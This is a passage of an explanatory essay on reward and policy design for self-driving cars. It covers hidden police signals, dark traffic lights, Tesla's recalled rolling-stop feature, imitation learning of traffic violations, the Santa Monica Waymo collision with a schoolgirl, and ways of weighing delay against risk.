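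A designer could drop the machine, give the policy a memory and penalise only collisions, in line with the textbook advice to reward outcomes. The policy would then learn to obey officers only as far as disobeying them leads to crashes. It could learn that cross traffic usually follows a raised palm, but if an officer cleared an intersection for an ambulance that was still two blocks away, the car would have little reason to wait.

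### Estimating a release the car cannot see

An officer can also wave the car on while a truck hides her, or walk away. A car that stays until it sees a release could then wait indefinitely, so it needs an estimate of whether the order still stands. If b is the probability that the car is still held and q is the chance of a release during the next second, then

b(next second) = b × (1 − q)

The chance of a release changes with what the car can see. While cross traffic is flowing, the officer has probably not released anyone on the car's street. Once cross traffic stops, a release becomes more likely. The table's values for q are invented, and each applies to the five seconds up to the time shown.

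| Seconds hidden | What the car sees | q | Probability still held | Expected penalty for going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cross traffic moving | 1% | 95% | 475 |
| 10 | Cross traffic stopped | 10% | 56% | 281 |
| 15 | Cars in the next lane setting off | 30% | 9% | 47 |
| 20 | Cars in the next lane still moving | 30% | 1.6% | 8 |

Waiting one more second takes 500qb points off the expected penalty for going. The car loses 1 point for that second if the officer has already released it, so the expected loss from waiting is 1 − b. The car should therefore go once 500qb is less than 1 − b, which happens here after 23 seconds. If the officer comes back into view earlier and repeats her signal, the estimate immediately becomes 0 or 100 per cent.

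In the example, starting early looks very hard to justify. Five seconds after the officer disappears from view, the expected penalty for going is still 475 points, while the penalty for waiting is almost zero. The car would wait at that point even if the penalty were 50 points instead of 500. If the view on 8 May was blocked as briefly as the filing suggests, almost any sensible weights would have kept the car in place, provided the system still had the officer's order in memory.

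The estimate can also mislead the car. Three human drivers illegally passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street while a Waymo car waited, so the table gives too much weight to the movement of other cars as evidence of permission. Memory also makes mistakes last longer. If the car misreads a gesture meant for someone else, a system without memory may correct itself in the next instant, but the machine stays in the held state until something releases it.

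Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. One answer is to require more evidence before obeying a signal to go than a signal to stop, because wrongly stopping delays the car, while wrongly going can put it in front of moving traffic. The car might stop for anyone who holds up a hand in the road, but pass a red light only if it determines with high confidence that the person has authority. Pranksters could then easily stop robotaxis, though they can already do so by standing in front of the cars.

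Stopping for an officer also carries risk. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles had a green light but slowed for a uniformed officer standing partly in the road and directing traffic, according to another of the company's crash reports to NHTSA (2026). The car and an SUV then collided, with no reported injuries. The stop may not have caused the collision, but drivers watching a green light have little reason to expect the car ahead to brake.

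### What may have gone wrong in the deployed car

AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently forgot the officer's order once it could no longer detect him. That fits the sequence of events and would be the same failure as in the two-state example. It is still an inference, because Waymo has not published its system's reward or memory design, and several other faults would produce the same manoeuvre. The system may have stored the order but treated the clear intersection as strong evidence that the officer had released the car. It may have taken a signal to the southbound car as meant for itself. Or the component that tracks people may have deleted the officer soon after he disappeared from view, leaving the planner no chance to use a stored order.

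A better reward would help with the first of these faults if training had taught the policy to trust an empty road too much. It would do little if the car misread a gesture or lost track of an object. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo traced similar behaviour at school buses to a faulty prediction.

### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

Cones and patrol cars can override the map, just as an officer overrides a traffic light. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's update in June improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and slowed the cars wherever they might be in one. AutoSpies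 still reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a separate recall for closed lanes on 19 November, while still working on the remedy. Its service on city streets continues as normal, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

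One of the incidents behind the ban resembles the problem of the hidden officer. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on 6 November. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. A single patrol car can control six lanes this way, so most lanes ahead are empty at any moment. A reward computed from the present scene would treat an empty lane as open, but a reward machine could keep the order to stay behind in force until the patrol car left the road. Waymo's system may have failed for this reason, but that is a guess. A reward machine's memory would not have helped in Phoenix in April, when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognised.

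### Dark signals in San Francisco

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. At an intersection with dark signals, a car gets no instruction to wait or go. California law requires drivers to stop, then allows them to proceed with caution when it is safe.

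Even the simple rule that every driver must stop requires some memory. At an all-way stop, drivers customarily go in the order they arrived, so the car has to record that order, which it can't work out from the positions of cars already waiting at their stop lines. It also has to record that it has already stopped, or the requirement to stop would keep applying and it would never leave.

The larger difficulty is deciding when to stop waiting. When an officer is holding a car, each extra second brings a chance that the officer will wave it through, which lowers the risk of going. At a dark signal, the first few seconds of waiting also lower the risk, because the car can see who else is there and whether they are yielding. After that, if traffic stays the same, waiting longer adds delay without making it safer to cross. A rule to wait whenever uncertain would have prevented the crash of 8 May,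 but at a dark signal it could leave a car standing until the power came back.

Rewards that count only the ego vehicle's own delay also understate the harm done by hesitation. Suppose a car blocks the only lane and another vehicle arrives behind it every six seconds. If the car stands there for T seconds, the vehicles behind it lose a total of about T²/12 seconds. After one minute, that is 300 seconds, five times the car's own delay. After ten minutes, it is 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours, which is 50 times the car's own delay. Holding up an ambulance in the queue would do far more harm than this total measures.

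A power cut also makes many cars hesitate at once. Remote assistance could plausibly turn this into gridlock, though it is only an inference that this happened in San Francisco. If 500 robotaxis each need help from a remote assistant once every three hours, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer, one assistant can just about handle them all. If the signals go dark, and every car reaches a dark intersection after each two minutes of driving and requests permission to cross, even ten assistants can answer only 30 requests a minute. The average car then gets an answer every 17 minutes or so and spends nearly 15 of those minutes waiting at an intersection. A designer who tested one car at a time would see only a 20-second wait and would probably consider it acceptable in return for a human check.

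Wrongly proceeding can do much more harm. The crash of 8 May happened at 8 miles an hour and damaged two cars, but a driver who doesn't notice a dark signal may come through at 35, and a pedestrian crossing in the dark has no protection. A designer therefore cannot simply lower the penalty for entering an intersection until the cars stop hesitating. It makes more sense to let the car edge forward after stopping, so that others can see that it plans to cross and it can see round the corner, and to let it go only if they yield. A car that still cannot decide could pull over if it can reach a free stretch of kerb.

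During a long power cut, police officers may take over some of the dark intersections and leave when they are needed more elsewhere. After an officer leaves, the car must not treat the road as open, because it has to stop and take its turn like everyone else. A reward machine with only two states would therefore need a third, for an intersection that nobody controls. The car also needs a way to tell whether an officer has left or is just hidden behind a bus.

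## Rolling stops and the gap between custom and written law

An all-way stop is an intersection with a stop sign on every approach. Drivers must come to a complete halt there even when nobody else is around, but many only slow to a crawl and carry on. This is called a rolling stop, and it is illegal but so common that other drivers hardly notice it. A designer has to choose whether the car follows the written rule or the custom. For about fifteen months, Tesla offered some of its customers a setting that allowed rolling stops.

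### A violation built as a feature

The setting belonged to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person at the wheel supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could travel through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour, roughly a jogging pace, without stopping first. Seven conditions had to hold:

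- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
- The system detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

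If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

Tesla introduced the rolling-stop feature on 20 October 2020. NHTSA discussed it with the company on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided to disable it the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, which a software update due in early February would fix. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the feature. Its stated reason for the recall was that entering an all-way stop without halting may increase the risk of a collision, and NHTSA described the danger similarly when it acknowledged the filing.

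In a letter titled *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told owners it had decided that a safety defect existed, although the feature had worked as designed. Tesla's engineers had set out the exact circumstances in which a car could ignore a stop sign, whereas Waymo's never meant their cars to pass stopped school buses. A recall can evidently cover behaviour that a company intended and that had not, as far as it knew, hurt anyone.

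The feature saved very little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 miles an hour to zero and speeds up again, both at 2 metres per second squared, loses about 1.25 seconds compared with one that keeps rolling, plus however long it stands still. But a full stop gives the system more time to detect something it missed. Two of the conditions required only that the system detect nobody, so they could be met when someone was there. If a pedestrian the system had missed stepped out, a rolling car that reacted after half a second and braked at 4 metres per second squared would travel another 2 metres before stopping.

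### How imitation learns a common violation

Tesla could disable its rolling-stop feature with one update because it was a separate function with its own conditions. A policy trained on recordings of human drivers can learn to make rolling stops without any engineer deciding that it should.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the drivers in the recordings roll through empty all-way stops and 30 per cent halt. (These shares are invented.) The policy gives rolling a probability q. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, scores the policy by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what each human did:

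L(q) = 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This score is highest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The policy that matches the drivers scores −0.61. One that rolls only 5 per cent of the time scores −2.11, and one that never rolls scores minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to something drivers did. The training loss is the negative of this score, so it penalises the policy for obeying the law where most drivers break it.

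The car's behaviour then depends on how it turns the learned probabilities into an action. If it picks at random in proportion to them, it rolls through 70 per cent of empty stops. If it always takes the most likely action, every car in the fleet rolls through all of them, even though some drivers stop. Engineers may instead train the policy to predict a speed with the smallest squared error. If the drivers who roll cross at 4 miles an hour and the rest stop, the policy learns the weighted average and crosses every empty intersection at 2.8 miles an hour, a speed that none of the drivers chose.

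The recordings also show when people make exceptions. If only 10 per cent of drivers roll when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, a policy that takes the most likely action stops there. This is an advantage over a crude written rule, because the policy learns when people consider a violation harmless. But it learns the judgement of whoever was driving, which may fall below the British legal standard of a careful and competent driver.

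Deleting the rolling stops from the training data would probably leave the policy with few examples of a full stop at an empty intersection, where it needs them. People presumably halt more often when someone else is around, so the remaining recordings would show mostly busy intersections. A test may not reveal the problem, because some benchmarks excuse a violation that the human driver in the recording also committed.

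### Adding a reward to imitation

A designer can keep the recordings and add a penalty for rolling. In the same example, if rolling costs c points and the imitation score has a weight of 1, training maximises

−cq + 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The best q falls as the penalty rises.

| Penalty for rolling (c) | Probability of rolling at an empty stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
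| 100 | 0.7% |

The probability of a rolling stop never reaches zero, because the imitation score would then be minus infinity. If the car always takes the most likely action, any penalty above 0.8 prevents rolling stops by bringing their probability below one half. A car that picks actions at random according to their probabilities needs a far larger penalty, or a separate check that blocks rolling stops.

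Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried this combination on a large scale at Waymo and Google. Their objective has the same form:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first average covers the policy's drives in a simulator, and the second covers recorded human driving. The weight λ sets how much the recordings count. Both terms guide the policy in situations that human drivers often met, but the reward mostly determines its behavior in rare situations because the recordings contain few examples of them.

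The reward has two parts, both penalties. The first starts when the car is less than a metre from the nearest vehicle and grows to 1 point at contact. The second starts within a metre of the road edge, reaches 1 point at the edge, and is capped at 2 points beyond it. Lu and colleagues kept the reward this simple because they expected the car to learn the rest of good driving through imitation.

The study used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of which were used for training. A separate model rated how likely each scene was to end in a collision or near miss. In the simulator, other road users only repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car collided or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. The last column compares the distance the car covered on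 the full test set with the distance the human driver covered.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, full test set | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. On the full test set, it did slightly worse than that method and drove less far. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it was larger (3.35 against 2.48 per cent) when both methods trained on all scenes. So the reward helped where human examples were scarce, but may have made driving somewhat worse in ordinary traffic.

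None of these figures measure obedience to stop signs. The reward contains no term for traffic rules, so rolling through an empty intersection carries no penalty, as in the first row of the earlier table. The reward may even have made the car more likely to break lane rules. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of imitation in the simulator. Seven of the combined method's failures came from entering another lane improperly, compared with none of imitation's. A car rewarded for keeping clear of vehicles, but not for staying in its lane, can gain reward by crossing the line. The sample is small, but Lu and colleagues attribute a few failures to the missing reward for traffic rules.

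Newer systems keep the combination and reward more kinds of behavior. Motional's, for example, explicitly rewards obeying traffic rules. The company has not published how much weight it gives to breaking a rule relative to driving like a human, but in the invented example that weight determines whether the car rolls through nearly half of all empty stops or hardly any.

### Whether a car should obey the letter of the law

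People who favour some flexibility argue that drivers rely on custom to predict each other. If nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, the driver behind may expect the car in front to keep moving, and may run into it when it halts. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated scenes, the car trained on reward alone slowed in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. That is weak evidence, because the vehicle behind was replaying a recording and could not brake. The Los Angeles collision in which a Waymo car slowed for a police officer at a green light is more relevant, though the slowing may not have caused the collision.

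At stop signs, a designer can avoid most of the surprise to drivers behind, without letting the car break the law, by rewarding early, gentle braking and penalising any failure to stop. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 30 metres and 4.5 seconds. At half that braking rate it needs 60 metres and 9 seconds, which gives the driver behind twice as long to notice that the car is stopping.

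Merging is a harder case than a deserted all-way stop, where following the written rule delays the car by only a second or two. A car that obeys the speed limit while merging may break a duty not to impede others. Suppose the limit is 35 miles an hour and traffic in the next lane travels at 42. If the car pulls in at the limit, 25 metres ahead of another, the driver behind will hit it in 8 seconds unless they slow down. If it waits for a gap large enough to merge at the limit, it may hold up everyone behind it until the street empties.

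Tesla's feature dealt with the easier case, because it operated only when no relevant moving cars were near the intersection. The car therefore usually had nobody to surprise or delay, so the argument from custom was weakest where the feature was active. The feature's defenders could still argue that the stop rule exists because human drivers misjudge whether a junction is empty, and that a system with cameras on every side misjudges it less often. That may well be true, but Tesla would need to support this with detection rates at such intersections, and the recall filing contains none.

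Rolling stops make crossing harder for pedestrians even when no car hits them. A person about to cross can take a stopped car as a sign that the driver has seen her. She can't assume that when the car is rolling at 5 miles an hour, and if enough cars roll through, she has to wait for each one to pass. Human drivers have already weakened this protection, and a fleet that imitates them could make the loss permanent. If the makers then train later policies on recordings of their own cars, rolling stops will also become more common in the training data.

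The maker also faces a different legal risk from a human driver, who might get a ticket for rolling through a stop sign. A company that programs the same manoeuvre repeats it across tens of thousands of cars and may have to recall them all.

Letting the driver choose does not settle the matter. A designer can give a learned policy a profile setting z as an extra input, written π(a | s, z), and train it with different reward weights for each value of z. An assertive profile might give more weight to progress and less to distance from other cars. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made their car cover much more ground without a major loss of safety, but that a large one degraded performance. Drivers may therefore be able to choose between cautious and brisk driving within the law. However, a driver cannot accept a risk on behalf of a pedestrian, and Tesla had to recall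 the rolling stop even though its drivers had opted in.

### The federal investigation of Tesla

Complaints about stopping continued after Tesla disabled the feature. Fortune (2023) reports that NHTSA pressed Tesla into recalling all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta in February 2023, partly because they did not always come to a complete stop or follow speed limits. Outsiders cannot tell whether those cars had learned the behaviour from human drivers.

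On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports involve cars that entered intersections against a red light or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. By 3 December, the number of complaints had grown from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

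Few of these violations look like imitation of human custom. Human drivers don't usually stop at a red light and then go while it is still red, as some of the Teslas seem to have done, or turn into oncoming traffic. Several incidents also happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software misread something about that place. NHTSA defines the alleged defect to include any response to a sign that may be a traffic violation, which would cover a rolling stop, but it does not list rolling stops among its examples. The investigation is therefore poor evidence against assertive driving itself.

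A supervised car that breaks minor rules on purpose creates a problem for its driver. She remains legally responsible, and NHTSA wants to know whether she has enough warning to intervene. If her car usually rolls through stop signs, then when it reaches the next one at low speed, she cannot tell whether it is about to roll through deliberately or has not seen a cyclist. If the car always stopped, the same movement would warn her that something was wrong.

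Failing to stop at a stop sign can be much more dangerous than the rolling-stop filing suggests. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. He does not establish why the car failed to stop, and missing the sign would be a different failure from deliberately rolling through it.

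Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 19 January 2026. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to answer the question about its software changes and whether it intends to file a recall. The investigation had apparently reached no outcome by mid-October 2026. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to that point and includes the investigation, but lists no upgrade or closure for it. NHTSA did upgrade a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility that March.

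### Driving faster than the limit

Speeding matters more than rolling through an empty intersection because it can last for the whole trip. At 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, a car saves 17 seconds a mile and carries 36 per cent more kinetic energy into any collision. The case for letting the car break the rule is also stronger for speeding, since a car that keeps to the limit among faster traffic invites tailgating and overtaking.

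One compromise is to let cars exceed the speed limit by a fixed tolerance. While seeking approval in the European Union, Tesla has promised that its cars will exceed limits by no more than 10 per cent, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robotaxi under lupp*. Regulators can check this more easily than a promise to drive with the flow of traffic, and it caps the extra kinetic energy at 21 per cent. But if the reward function rewards progress and penalises speed only beyond the tolerance, it favours driving at 55 kilometres an hour wherever the limit is 50. The tolerance then raises the effective limit by 10 per cent everywhere, outside a school as well as on an empty ring road.

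Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports a petition in the United States alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones while the lower limit is in force. NHTSA estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence is three social media videos and four incidents counted by the agency, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

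If the allegation is true, imitation is one of several possible causes. Suppose a street has a limit of 35 miles an hour, reduced to 20 while a beacon flashes at the start and end of the school day. If 95 per cent of recorded trips took place at other times and the network cannot detect the beacon, the most likely speed in its data is about 35, whatever the hour. If it can detect the beacon, it still copies the drivers who ignored the lower limit. A penalty for speeding during training would correct this copying. If the network cannot detect the beacon, engineers would have to improve its detection or give the car a map with the school's hours.

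## How much speed to give up for a hidden pedestrian

A car can keep to the speed limit and still be going too fast to stop for a child it cannot see. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 miles an hour, in a 25 zone, past a queue of vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl ran out between two of the vehicles, and the car hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

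### The collision and the two investigations

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the Waymo car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

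NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles. The discrepancy would matter to a designer because a rule to slow down beside double-parked vehicles might not apply to a queue at a stop sign. Police said the girl crossed the street away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

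Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's own peer-reviewed model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph speed but gives no impact speed, and neither agency has endorsed the 14 mph estimate. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports criticism from labour leaders and calls for a suspension.

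NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA later asked how the company determines the speed limit in a school zone and how its cars detect children and groups of children, in questions that Waymo reproduces in its reply. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation in November but reported no outcome.

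### How starting speed becomes impact speed

Suppose a car travels at speed v when a child comes into view d metres ahead. It covers vt metres during a reaction time t, then brakes at a constant rate a. It reaches her at

v_impact = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

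The table assumes a distance of 7.5 metres and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. With those assumptions, reaction times of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds roughly reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds. All of these values were chosen to fit those speeds and were not measured in the crash. The last column shows a distracted driver.

| Starting speed (mph) | Impact speed, 0.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 0.8 s reaction | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction |
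|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stops | Stops | 6.7 |
| 15 | Stops | 8.7 | 15 |
| 17 | 5.5 | 13.8 | 17 |
| 20 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 20 |

Under these assumptions, Waymo's whole claimed advantage comes from braking 0.3 seconds sooner. Slowing down beforehand helps as much. A driver who takes 0.8 seconds to start braking but is going 15 miles an hour at the start hits the child at 8.7 miles an hour instead of 13.8.

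Waymo's figures also imply that a similar car would have stopped in time from 15 miles an hour. Steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount for each metre. The car slowed from 17 to about 6, which reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 the square is only 225, so a car that detected the girl at the same distance, reacted as quickly and braked as hard would have stopped before reaching her. This doesn't prove that she would have escaped injury, since a slower car would have been somewhere else on the street when she ran out.

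The 14 mph figure seems to be based on a human driver who was also going 17 mph. If so, it reflects only the difference in braking and leaves out the choice of speed, which NHTSA is asking about. A careful parent might have passed that queue at 12 mph, although plenty of drivers would have been doing 25.

### Putting a price on the delay

A car takes 13.2 seconds to cover 100 metres at 17 miles an hour and 22.4 seconds at 10, so slowing to 10 adds about nine seconds. Slowing to 15 adds less than two seconds.

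A reward function can weigh this delay against expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. If the reward is in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, the designer can check each weight against outside evidence. For deaths, that evidence could be the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020 and is now higher. At the 2020 value, 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, for a total of $11.6 million to prevent one death on average.

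The cost of driving 100 metres at speed v is then

C(v) = (value of a second) × 100/v + p × H(v)

where p is the probability that a child runs out in front of the car on that stretch, and H(v) is the average harm in dollars if one does. Suppose the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and the child is equally likely to appear at any distance up to 20 metres. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the impact speed and reaches 5 per cent of $11.6 million at 20 miles an hour. The car reacts in half a second and brakes as before. The invented probabilities are one in 100,000 at school drop-off and one in 100 million at midnight.

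| Speed (mph) | Value of the time | Average harm if a child runs out | Total cost at drop-off | Total cost at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4¢ | $21,400 | 33.8¢ | 12.4¢ |
| 15 | 8.3¢ | $80,900 | 89.2¢ | 8.4¢ |
| 17 | 7.3¢ | $122,800 | 130.1¢ | 7.4¢ |
| 20 | 6.2¢ | $212,400 | 218.6¢ | 6.4¢ |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 halves the time but multiplies the harm by ten, because a faster car is less often able to stop and hits harder when it can't. At midnight, the fastest speed in the table costs the least. At drop-off, 10 costs the least of the four speeds, though the best speed overall would be about 7. Driving at 10 costs less than driving at 17 if a child runs out more than once in two million passes. Raising the value of a statistical life by a quarter changes that threshold to once in 2.5 million, so an error in the estimated probability is likely to matter far more than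 an outdated dollar figure.

To train on this, the designer could subtract 0.56 cents from the reward for every second and, after a collision with a child, $1,450 times the square of the impact speed in miles an hour. The policy would also need the time of day and the school's location as inputs. Otherwise, it would have to use the same speed in both cases.

Rare events make learning slow, so a simulator might have a child run out from behind a parked van once in 100 passes instead of once in 100,000. The designer then has to divide the collision penalty by 1,000. Otherwise the car learns to drive as if children ran out 1,000 times as often as they really do, and it crawls past every parked van.

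### Who saves the time and who takes the risk

The calculation weighs nine seconds against a child's injury, but different people would gain the time and suffer the injury. Estimates of the value of a statistical life rest mainly on risks that people accept for themselves, for example in return for higher wages. A child at the kerb has not accepted the risk and gains nothing from a quicker trip. In Santa Monica, the car had no passenger, so the time saved would have benefited Waymo, its next customer and anyone driving behind.

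A separate objection is that no number of trivial delays can outweigh a life. At $20 an hour, $11.6 million equals 580,000 hours, or about 227 million passes at nine seconds each, so the reward accepts one death to avoid 227 million delays that hardly anyone would notice. Counting more people's time also has the uncomfortable result of justifying faster driving past children on busier streets. If five drivers are stuck behind the car, slowing down costs six times as much, and the car should keep to 10 only if a child runs out more than once in about 330,000 passes.

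Defenders of pricing can reply that a car has to choose some speed, and any choice implies a price. With the drop-off probability above, a designer who picks 17 over 10 implicitly values the passenger's time at roughly $400 an hour. Refusing all such trades leads back to a strict priority for safety, under which the car might have to crawl past every parked van. A designer could also cap the risk that the car may impose on anyone outside it, and weigh time against harm only below that cap. Then delays to other drivers, however many, could not justify exposing the child to a risk above the cap.

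### Reasonable assumptions instead of a price

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't put a price on time or injury. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Self-driving Cars*. The model sets hard limits based on the worst behaviour that a car should reasonably expect from others. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

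d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_f. With both cars at 30 miles an hour, a response time of 0.5 seconds and rates of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and b_f, the distance is about 22 metres. If the front car stops faster than b_f allows, for example by hitting a wall, the rear car may hit it but is not to blame under the model.

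In places with limited visibility, RSS requires a car to allow for people it cannot yet see, who may appear and move at up to a speed that is reasonable for the place. A simplified calculation shows what this could mean beside a row of stationary vehicles. Suppose the car passes w metres to the side of them and a hidden child may run out at speed u, so that she needs w/u seconds to reach its path. If the car is far enough from the gap when she appears, it can stop. If it is too close to stop, its front must pass the gap before she gets there. One of these always holds if

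v ≤ 2a(w/u − t)

where a is again the braking rate and t the reaction time. With 7 metres per second squared and half a second, the maximum speeds are as follows.

| Assumed speed of the child | 1.5 m to the side | 2 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 15.7 mph | 26 mph |
| 2 m/s (brisk walk) | 7.8 mph | 15.7 mph |
| 3 m/s (running) | No safe speed | 5.2 mph |

The formula covers only collisions with the front of the car, and the child could still run into its side. Moving the car half a metre further out allows a much higher speed.

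The assumed speed of the child matters even more. The NTSB says the girl crossed "at a rapid pace". A designer who assumes that children walk could let the car pass at 15 miles an hour and would blame a running child for the collision. But running children are easy to foresee outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. RSS works as a hard constraint, and its assumptions are few enough for a regulator to inspect. But it doesn't account for how likely a child is to be there, so the car drives past the school as slowly at midnight as at drop-off unless the designer varies the assumptions with time and place.

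### A reward with a separate limit on risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a car with an ordinary reward and a separate measure of the risk to everyone on the road. The reward gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle). It also rewards progress and driving at the desired speed, and penalises jerky acceleration.

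The risk in each possible collision is its probability multiplied by its harm. Harm rises with the change in speed the collision causes, which depends on the masses involved. If a 2,100 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg cyclist at 10 metres a second, the formula gives a harm of 0.060 for the cyclist and 0.012 for the car. Li and Okhrin otherwise treat all road users alike, listing one set of coefficients, so a given change in speed counts as equally harmful to a cyclist and to somebody with a seat belt and an airbag.

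The total cost combines the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm however unlikely, all with equal weight. Training looks for the highest expected return J(π) among policies whose expected total cost D(π) stays within a limit η. The algorithm does this by maximising

J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

and raising λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The price of risk therefore adjusts during training until the car complies, whereas in a weighted sum it is fixed from the start.

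Li and Okhrin trained the system in a simulator on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. Risk was close to zero most of the time, so the algorithm trained again on the moments where its predictions of reward or cost had been furthest off. For comparison, one version considered only the risk to the self-driving car. The table shows average risk scores. The first two versions had no limit, and the rest had the strictest of three limits.

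| Training | Risk to the ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit on the ego vehicle's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

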